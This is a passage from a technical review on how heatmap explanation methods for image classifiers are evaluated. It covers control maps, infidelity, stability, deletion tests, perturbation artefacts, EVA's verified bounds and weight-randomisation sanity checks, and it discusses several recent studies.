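The oddest result in the benchmark is that SmoothGrad took less time than a single plain gradient. Processing all the noisy copies at once could bring its time close to that of one gradient, but not below it. The gradient multiplied by the image needs the same passes as the plain gradient but took 22 milliseconds, so the plain gradient's time probably includes about 10 milliseconds of something else. If that is start-up time averaged over 1,000 photographs, it would total about 10 seconds per network. VarGrad runs the same passes as SmoothGrad but took 40 milliseconds. Differences of up to a factor of two between the fast methods are therefore no guide to how much computation they need.

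With the settings that Petsiuk and colleagues used, occlusion needs 441 passes and RISE at least 4,000, but in this comparison occlusion took 16 times as long as RISE. Nishankar and colleagues don't report how many masks RISE used or the step of occlusion's sliding square. Occlusion's eleven seconds would fit 441 passes of 25 milliseconds each, run one at a time. At that rate, LIME's 1.5 seconds would allow only about 60 altered images, whereas its default is 1,000. So few samples could explain why LIME was the least stable method, and a larger number might make it more stable. The comparison ran each method at only one setting, so it cannot show how extra passes would affect any of them.

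Each stability score is based on three nearby images, and the random methods were all run with a single seed. The networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so some of the differences attributed to design could be due to size.

The benchmark's biggest limitation for anyone choosing a hybrid method is its selection of methods. Only SmoothGrad, VarGrad and GradientSHAP average gradients over randomly altered images. None of the thirteen optimises a mask, as I-GOS does, or uses gradients to choose masks, as SISE and Group-CAM do. On older graphics cards, Group-CAM took 0.09 seconds per image and I-GOS about 6 seconds. These times would place them on either side of RISE, at 0.67 seconds, in the range where the benchmark has the fewest methods.

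## Tests of the measurements themselves

The faithfulness correlation did not distinguish between the methods in the 2026 comparison, so it is reasonable to question the other scores too. The simplest check is to score heatmaps that are unrelated to the classifier. If they score as well as real explanations, either the explanations or the measure is poor.

### Heatmaps that ignore the classifier

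*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a network that estimates whether a photograph in a product review is AI-generated. It scores 15 explanation methods and three control maps that never use the network: random noise, a blob in the centre of the image, and the edges in the photograph.

On 184 images, infidelity (lower is better) was 3.31 for integrated gradients, 2.14 for Grad-CAM and 1.22 for Grad-CAM++. Constant maps, which are the same for every image, scored about 1.1 to 1.2. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the three methods' heatmaps predicted the effect of hiding part of an image less accurately than maps that contain no information about the image.

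Part of this may come from the infidelity measure itself. The test hides a fifth of the image each time and rescales each heatmap to fit as well as possible. Suppose three such changes lower the score by 1, 2 and 3. A uniform map implies the same drop every time. At its best scale that drop is 2, so its average squared error is 0.67. A second map implies drops of −1, 0 and 1. These have a perfect correlation of 1 with the real drops, but each is too low by 2. Rescaling can't fix that, so the map's error is 4. Infidelity can therefore favour a map that gets the average drop right over one that gets the differences right. This may worsen the score of integrated gradients, because its positive and negative values can cancel.

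Real methods did better in a deletion test. Kuturin and colleagues blurred regions in the order each heatmap ranked them and measured how much further the network's score fell than with the random map. The table shows this advantage for 200 photographs with a local AI edit and 60 fully generated images. The last column shows how often the map's highest point fell inside the edited area.

| Map | Advantage, edited | Advantage, generated | Highest point on the edit |
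|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.177 | 0.106 | – |
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 | 60.5% |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 | 42.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.128 | 0.069 | 30.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.069 | 17.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | −0.042 | 9.8% |
| Centre blob (control) | 0.037 | −0.058 | 56.0% |
| Edges (control) | 0.015 | −0.037 | 65.0% |

Twelve of the 15 real methods clearly beat the random map on edited photographs, and eight did so on generated ones. Neither the blob, the edge map nor any version of Grad-CAM did. Integrated gradients therefore did worse than the controls on infidelity but better on deletion, although the two tests may have used different versions of the network.

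The results depend heavily on the version of the classifier. An earlier version labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and on those photographs no method clearly beat the random map. A method can therefore fail to beat a control because the classifier's score barely moves, rather than because the method is bad.

The controls were hardest to beat at locating the edits. The edge map's highest point landed on the edit more often than that of any real method with a usable sample. RISE scored 80%, but only five of its 200 maps had any positive values. Results were closer on other localisation measures. The best real method (0.466) and the centre blob (0.462) effectively tied on a measure of how well a map ranks edited pixels above the rest. Occlusion placed 28.7% of its positive value on the edit, compared with 25.2% for the edge map.

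The centre blob does well because large edits usually cover the centre, so a localisation score means little without the blob's score on the same photographs. Among the smallest edits with enough photographs to compare, the best explanation method beat the blob by 0.336 to 0.290. The edited area is also an imprecise target, because editing tools change pixels outside the specified area. For one tool, 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the specified area in the median photograph.

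### Why stability alone is worthless

The stability score is 1 minus the rank correlation between the heatmaps of an image and a slightly noisy copy. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score near 1 means that the noise reshuffled the ranking almost completely. The constant maps scored 0.00, while integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scored between 0.91 and 1.09. These figures are rough because the standard settings in this study use only ten images and two noisy copies of each, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

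Constant maps are an extreme case, but the same problem affects real methods. Take any heatmap $\Phi$ and blend it with a fixed blob $C$:

$$\Phi_t = (1-t)\,\Phi + t\,C.$$

The blob never changes, so every change in the heatmap is multiplied by $1-t$. With $t=0.5$, max-sensitivity halves before any rescaling. That reduction is as large as the one SmoothGrad achieved on ImageNet in the experiments by Yeh and colleagues, but the blob adds no information about the classifier. Only a fidelity score on which the blob itself does badly can show whether a gain in stability came from removing noise or from adding something irrelevant.

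Daroya and colleagues handle this by also requiring heatmaps to change when the prediction does. Grad-CAM had the best combined score in 65% of their combinations of network and dataset, and the highest average (64.7%, compared with 57.9% for SmoothGrad). It did worst on a dataset of bird species, where telling classes apart depends on small details. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's large highlighted areas make it stable but hide differences.

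### Scores that fall for the wrong reason

Hiding pixels may lower a class score because it removes information or because the altered image is unlike the training data. Only the first effect is evidence about the heatmap. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (Brocki and Chung, 2022) proposed a way to put an upper limit on the second effect.

The test blurs the pixels of many images, once from the most important down and once from the least important up, and plots the network's accuracy. Let $F$ be the accuracy lost (the area above the curve) when the most important pixels are blurred first, and $U$ the accuracy lost when the least important are blurred first. Each is the sum of an information part and an artefact part, and the aim is to find the artefact part of $F$, $F_A$.

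To do so, they repeat the experiment with masks borrowed from other images and shifted by 10 to 100 pixels. A borrowed mask says nothing about which pixels matter in this image, so both orders should remove about the same amount of information. Any remaining difference between the two losses, $F^s - U^s$, must come from artefacts. Since the artefacts in the second order can't exceed its total loss $U$,

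$$F_A \le U + F^s - U^s.$$

For example, suppose $F$ is 0.10, $U$ is 0.02, and the borrowed masks give 0.05 and 0.04. Artefacts account for at most 0.03 of the loss, so the information part lies between 0.07 and 0.10. A second method with a range of 0.03 to 0.05 would be clearly worse, but one with a range of 0.06 to 0.09 could not be ranked against the first.

Brocki and Chung applied this to ResNet-50 and four gradient methods on ImageNet. The possible error from artefacts was small enough that they could rank the methods, and all four did better than a random order. SmoothGrad was best with 20% of the pixels blurred. At 40%, it was level with a variant that squares the gradients before averaging.

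This is good evidence that artefacts don't make such tests useless, but it doesn't extend to every method. The calculation assumes that a mask causes the same artefacts on another image as on the image it was made for. Brocki and Chung defend this assumption by contrasting ordinary masks with adversarial patterns, which an optimiser tailors to one image. But I-GOS and other mask searches also tailor their masks to one image, and some of those masks have turned out to be adversarial. Such a mask could lose its harmful effect on another image, and the calculation would then underestimate the artefacts. The limit also applies to an average over many images, so it can't show whether one heatmap scored well because of an artefact.

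The choice of fill can still change a result. When Kuturin and colleagues replaced blur with the average colour on their earlier network, their superpixel methods went from scoring below the random map to scoring above it. None of these differences was statistically clear. In one case, a few photographs produced a large average advantage of 2.36, but the method beat the random map on only 53 of 120.

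Besides ROAD's less visible fill, researchers have tried several ways to keep test images realistic. A generative model can fill in the missing region without leaving a grey square, but given a dog's body, it may well paint a new head and so restore the evidence the test was meant to remove. Kuturin and colleagues point out that this method is also useless for AI-image detectors, because the painted region contains the traces they are built to detect. When an edited photograph has an original, the original pixels make a better fill. The flips and brightness changes that Daroya and colleagues use are a fairer test of the network, because its training included such changes, but they can't show what happens when evidence is removed.

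### Methods that optimise their own test

A method that searches for masks with a low class score will do well on deletion if the search works at all. Similarly, a program could try every ranking of the regions and return the one with the best insertion score. No other method could beat it on that test with those regions, whatever the classifier had learned. Its score would come from exhaustive search, so it would not be evidence that the test measures the right thing. The same concern applies to greedy search, iGOS++ and Expected Grad-CAM, each of which optimises a quantity close to one used to evaluate it.

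One reply is that if a faithful heatmap is defined as one that identifies the regions whose removal changes the class score most, then the ranking with the best test score is the most faithful. On this view, designing a method to optimize that test score is no more objectionable than designing a route planner to find short routes.

The reply holds if the user cares only about the exact changes made in the test. Usually, though, the user wants to know what the classifier would do without an object, and blur or grey paint only stands in for its absence. A search can then select masks that benefit from artefacts of the fill. Suppose 1,000 masks all remove equally important evidence, but each also shifts the class score by a random artefact with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best mask will look about 0.16 better than average, an advantage that would disappear with a different fill whose artefacts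 are unrelated. This bias grows with the number of masks tested, so a method that tests only a few benefits less.

The deletion test by Kuturin and colleagues has a milder version of the problem. Occlusion makes its heatmap by blurring one patch at a time, and the test then scores the heatmap by blurring patches. The researchers acknowledge that this favours perturbation methods. This bias can't explain all of the results, since SmoothGrad and integrated gradients also beat the random map.

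An independent test would need at least a fill that the method did not use in its search. Someone who optimised a mask with blur could score it with ROAD's fill or with the original pixels of an edited photograph. The test would also need its settings fixed in advance, so that nobody can choose the fill that gives their method the best score.

Stronger tests use a classifier whose evidence is already known. One example is the network that Yeh and colleagues trained to rely on captions. Another is the chest X-ray classifier that relied on printed characters, a fault confirmed by removing them. Daroya and colleagues find artificial datasets informative but object that they don't reflect how people typically use networks. A classifier with one planted cue is indeed easier to explain than one that combines hundreds of cues.

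Tests with people are independent in another way, since no method can optimise for them directly. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on several heatmap methods, reports that the methods were good enough to reveal biases in simpler cases but of little use to real users in complex ones. The result is sobering, as Fel helped to develop such methods, but the tests measured usefulness rather than faithfulness. A heatmap could be faithful and still leave a person unable to predict what the network will do.

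### EVA and proven bounds

Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, start from a different idea of importance. A region is important if small changes to it can help another class overtake the predicted one. Their method, EVA, considers every change $\delta$ within a set limit $B$ and finds the greatest lead that any other class $c'$ could gain over the predicted class $c$:

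$$\mathrm{AO}(B) = \max_{\delta\in B,\ c'\neq c}\big(f_{c'}(x+\delta) - f_c(x+\delta)\big).$$

A negative value means no allowed change can alter the prediction. EVA then freezes a region $u$, recalculates the lead while the rest of the image can still change, and takes the drop as the region's importance.

In the example with two dogs, suppose another class has a fixed score of 0.5 and each dog can fade completely. The "dog" score can fall to 0, which gives the other class a lead of 0.5. With the first dog frozen, the "dog" score stays at 1 and the lead drops by 1, to −0.5, so that dog's importance is 1. The second dog also gets 1, and an irrelevant tree gets 0. If each dog can fade only by half, the "dog" score never drops and both dogs get 0. EVA can therefore detect duplicate evidence only if the limit on fading is large enough.

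EVA calculates the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could produce, layer by layer, to get an upper bound on the lead across all allowed changes. Random sampling would be a poor way to find the largest lead, because an image has so many pixels that random changes rarely combine into the worst case. EVA's bound can be too high, however. For example, if a network computes $x - x$ for an $x$ between 0 and 1, the answer is always 0, but the simplest method treats the two terms separately and gives a range from −1 to 1. Each bound is guaranteed to hold, but the guarantee does not extend to EVA's importance score, which is the difference between two such bounds.

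Tighter bounds produced better heatmaps. On handwritten digits, the insertion score rose from 0.588 with the simplest bounds to 0.736 with the tightest. A version of EVA that used random samples scored 0.621 and took 11 times as long. But on CIFAR-10 the sampled version did slightly better on two of the four measures, so the clearest benefit of the bounds is speed.

Tight bounds require too much computation for ImageNet. Fel and colleagues therefore estimate the range of values at the second-to-last layer by sampling and apply exact bounds only to what follows it. Samples miss the extremes, so this version has no guarantee. It took about 65 seconds per image, compared with 12 for RISE.

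### When the measures disagree

Fel and colleagues scored EVA and ten other methods on deletion, insertion, μ-fidelity (a version of the faithfulness correlation) and robustness. To measure robustness, they find the smallest change confined to the top-ranked regions that alters the prediction, repeat this for more and more regions, and take the area under the curve. Lower is better. These are some of the results for ImageNet photographs and the VGG-16 network:

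| Method | Deletion | Insertion | μ-fidelity | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.057 | 0.126 | 0.035 | 0.769 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.051 | 0.069 | 0.019 | 0.809 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.073 | 0.232 | 0.036 | 0.817 |
| RISE | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.154 | 0.818 |
| Greedy-AS | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.612 |
| EVA | 0.070 | 0.289 | 0.048 | 0.758 |

The table only partly supports the paper's claim that RISE and SmoothGrad do well on all the fidelity measures but "collapse" on robustness. RISE has the best μ-fidelity and a good insertion score, and is second from last on robustness. SmoothGrad has the best deletion score, but it has the lowest μ-fidelity of all 11 methods and a poor insertion score. "Collapse" is also too strong for ImageNet, where RISE is only 8% worse than EVA. The word fits better on CIFAR-10, where RISE scored 0.385 and EVA 0.025.

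The measures disagree across all 11 methods, not just these two. The rank correlation is −0.31 between deletion and insertion, −0.16 between insertion and robustness, and 0.11 between deletion and robustness. With so few methods, correlations this small could easily be chance, so a method's rank on one measure was almost no help in predicting its rank on another. Much of the conflict between deletion and insertion comes from the kind of map each method produces. The four methods with the best deletion scores all score single pixels, while the five with the best insertion scores produce coarser or smoother maps.

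Robustness differs for a better reason. It measures the effect of small changes chosen to do the most damage, whereas RISE measures the effect of hiding large areas. As with infidelity, the right choice depends on which changes matter to the user.

Greedy-AS is an example of circular scoring. This older method picks regions by running the same adversarial attack that the robustness test uses. It has the best robustness score on all three datasets but the worst insertion score on ImageNet and on handwritten digits. EVA has a related advantage. Fel and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, it eventually finds the best possible set of pixels for the robustness test. EVA's results on measures it was not designed for are therefore better evidence, particularly on handwritten digits, where it has the best deletion, insertion and μ-fidelity scores.

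### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that doesn't require hiding pixels. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second version, they trained the network on shuffled labels. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't be explaining what the network learned. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed. Guided backpropagation, which SWAG depends on, largely failed because its maps hardly changed when the later layers were randomized.

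The weight-randomization check is easy to pass. A program that turned the network's weights into random speckle would pass, since new weights would give new speckle. The check is therefore most useful alongside a stability test. A constant map passes the stability test but fails this check. Speckle that depended only on the weights and ignored the image would pass both, so even together the two tests cannot replace a measure of fidelity.

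Daroya and colleagues question whether anyone can predict how a heatmap should respond to scrambled weights. They instead save copies of a network during normal training and compare each copy's heatmaps with those of the finished network. For Grad-CAM and LIME, the heatmaps became more similar to the final ones as the network's accuracy improved. This test is more natural than scrambling weights, but it doesn't show whether the heatmaps mark the right pixels.

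Attention rollout, one of the methods Kuturin and colleagues tested, shows why several kinds of test are necessary. It combines the attention weights of all the layers in the network's image encoder but ignores the small final part that turns the encoder's output into a verdict. The researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained only that final part, so training it on shuffled labels would have produced the same heatmap. Yet attention rollout came third in the deletion test on both sets of photographs and was the most stable method they measured. It may correctly mark the regions that supply most of the encoder's information, but it can't show how the verdict depends on that information.

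### Similar networks with different explanations

Researchers might check a heatmap by comparing it with one from another network that does the same job equally well. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) tested whether such heatmaps agree. They trained a small final part for each of six pretrained networks to predict people's authenticity ratings of 1,367 AI-generated images. They trained ten versions per network, with different random starting weights and different divisions of the images.

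Grad-CAM heatmaps from the ten versions of the same type of network were similar, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Grad-CAM heatmaps from different types generally showed weak to moderate agreement, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. Heatmaps made by masking small squares had correlations near zero, except between the two VGG networks (0.35). LIME heatmaps also agreed poorly across networks.

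Agreement within each type is high partly because all ten versions share the same fixed feature maps. The near-zero correlations may also exaggerate the differences, since finely detailed maps are less likely to match than smooth ones. Two networks with similar overall accuracy can also make different predictions for the same image.

Still, some of the disagreement between heatmaps probably reflects real differences between the networks. Once the researchers controlled for ratings of image quality, the VGG networks' predictions barely correlated with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four networks. The VGG networks had apparently learned to judge quality, so their heatmaps should look different.

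The same thing could happen with the photographs of wolves in snow. One network could learn to recognise the animal and another the snow, and both would do equally well on similar photographs even though their correct heatmaps would have nothing in common. Removing the snow and running each network again can show whether either heatmap is right, but comparing the two heatmaps can't.
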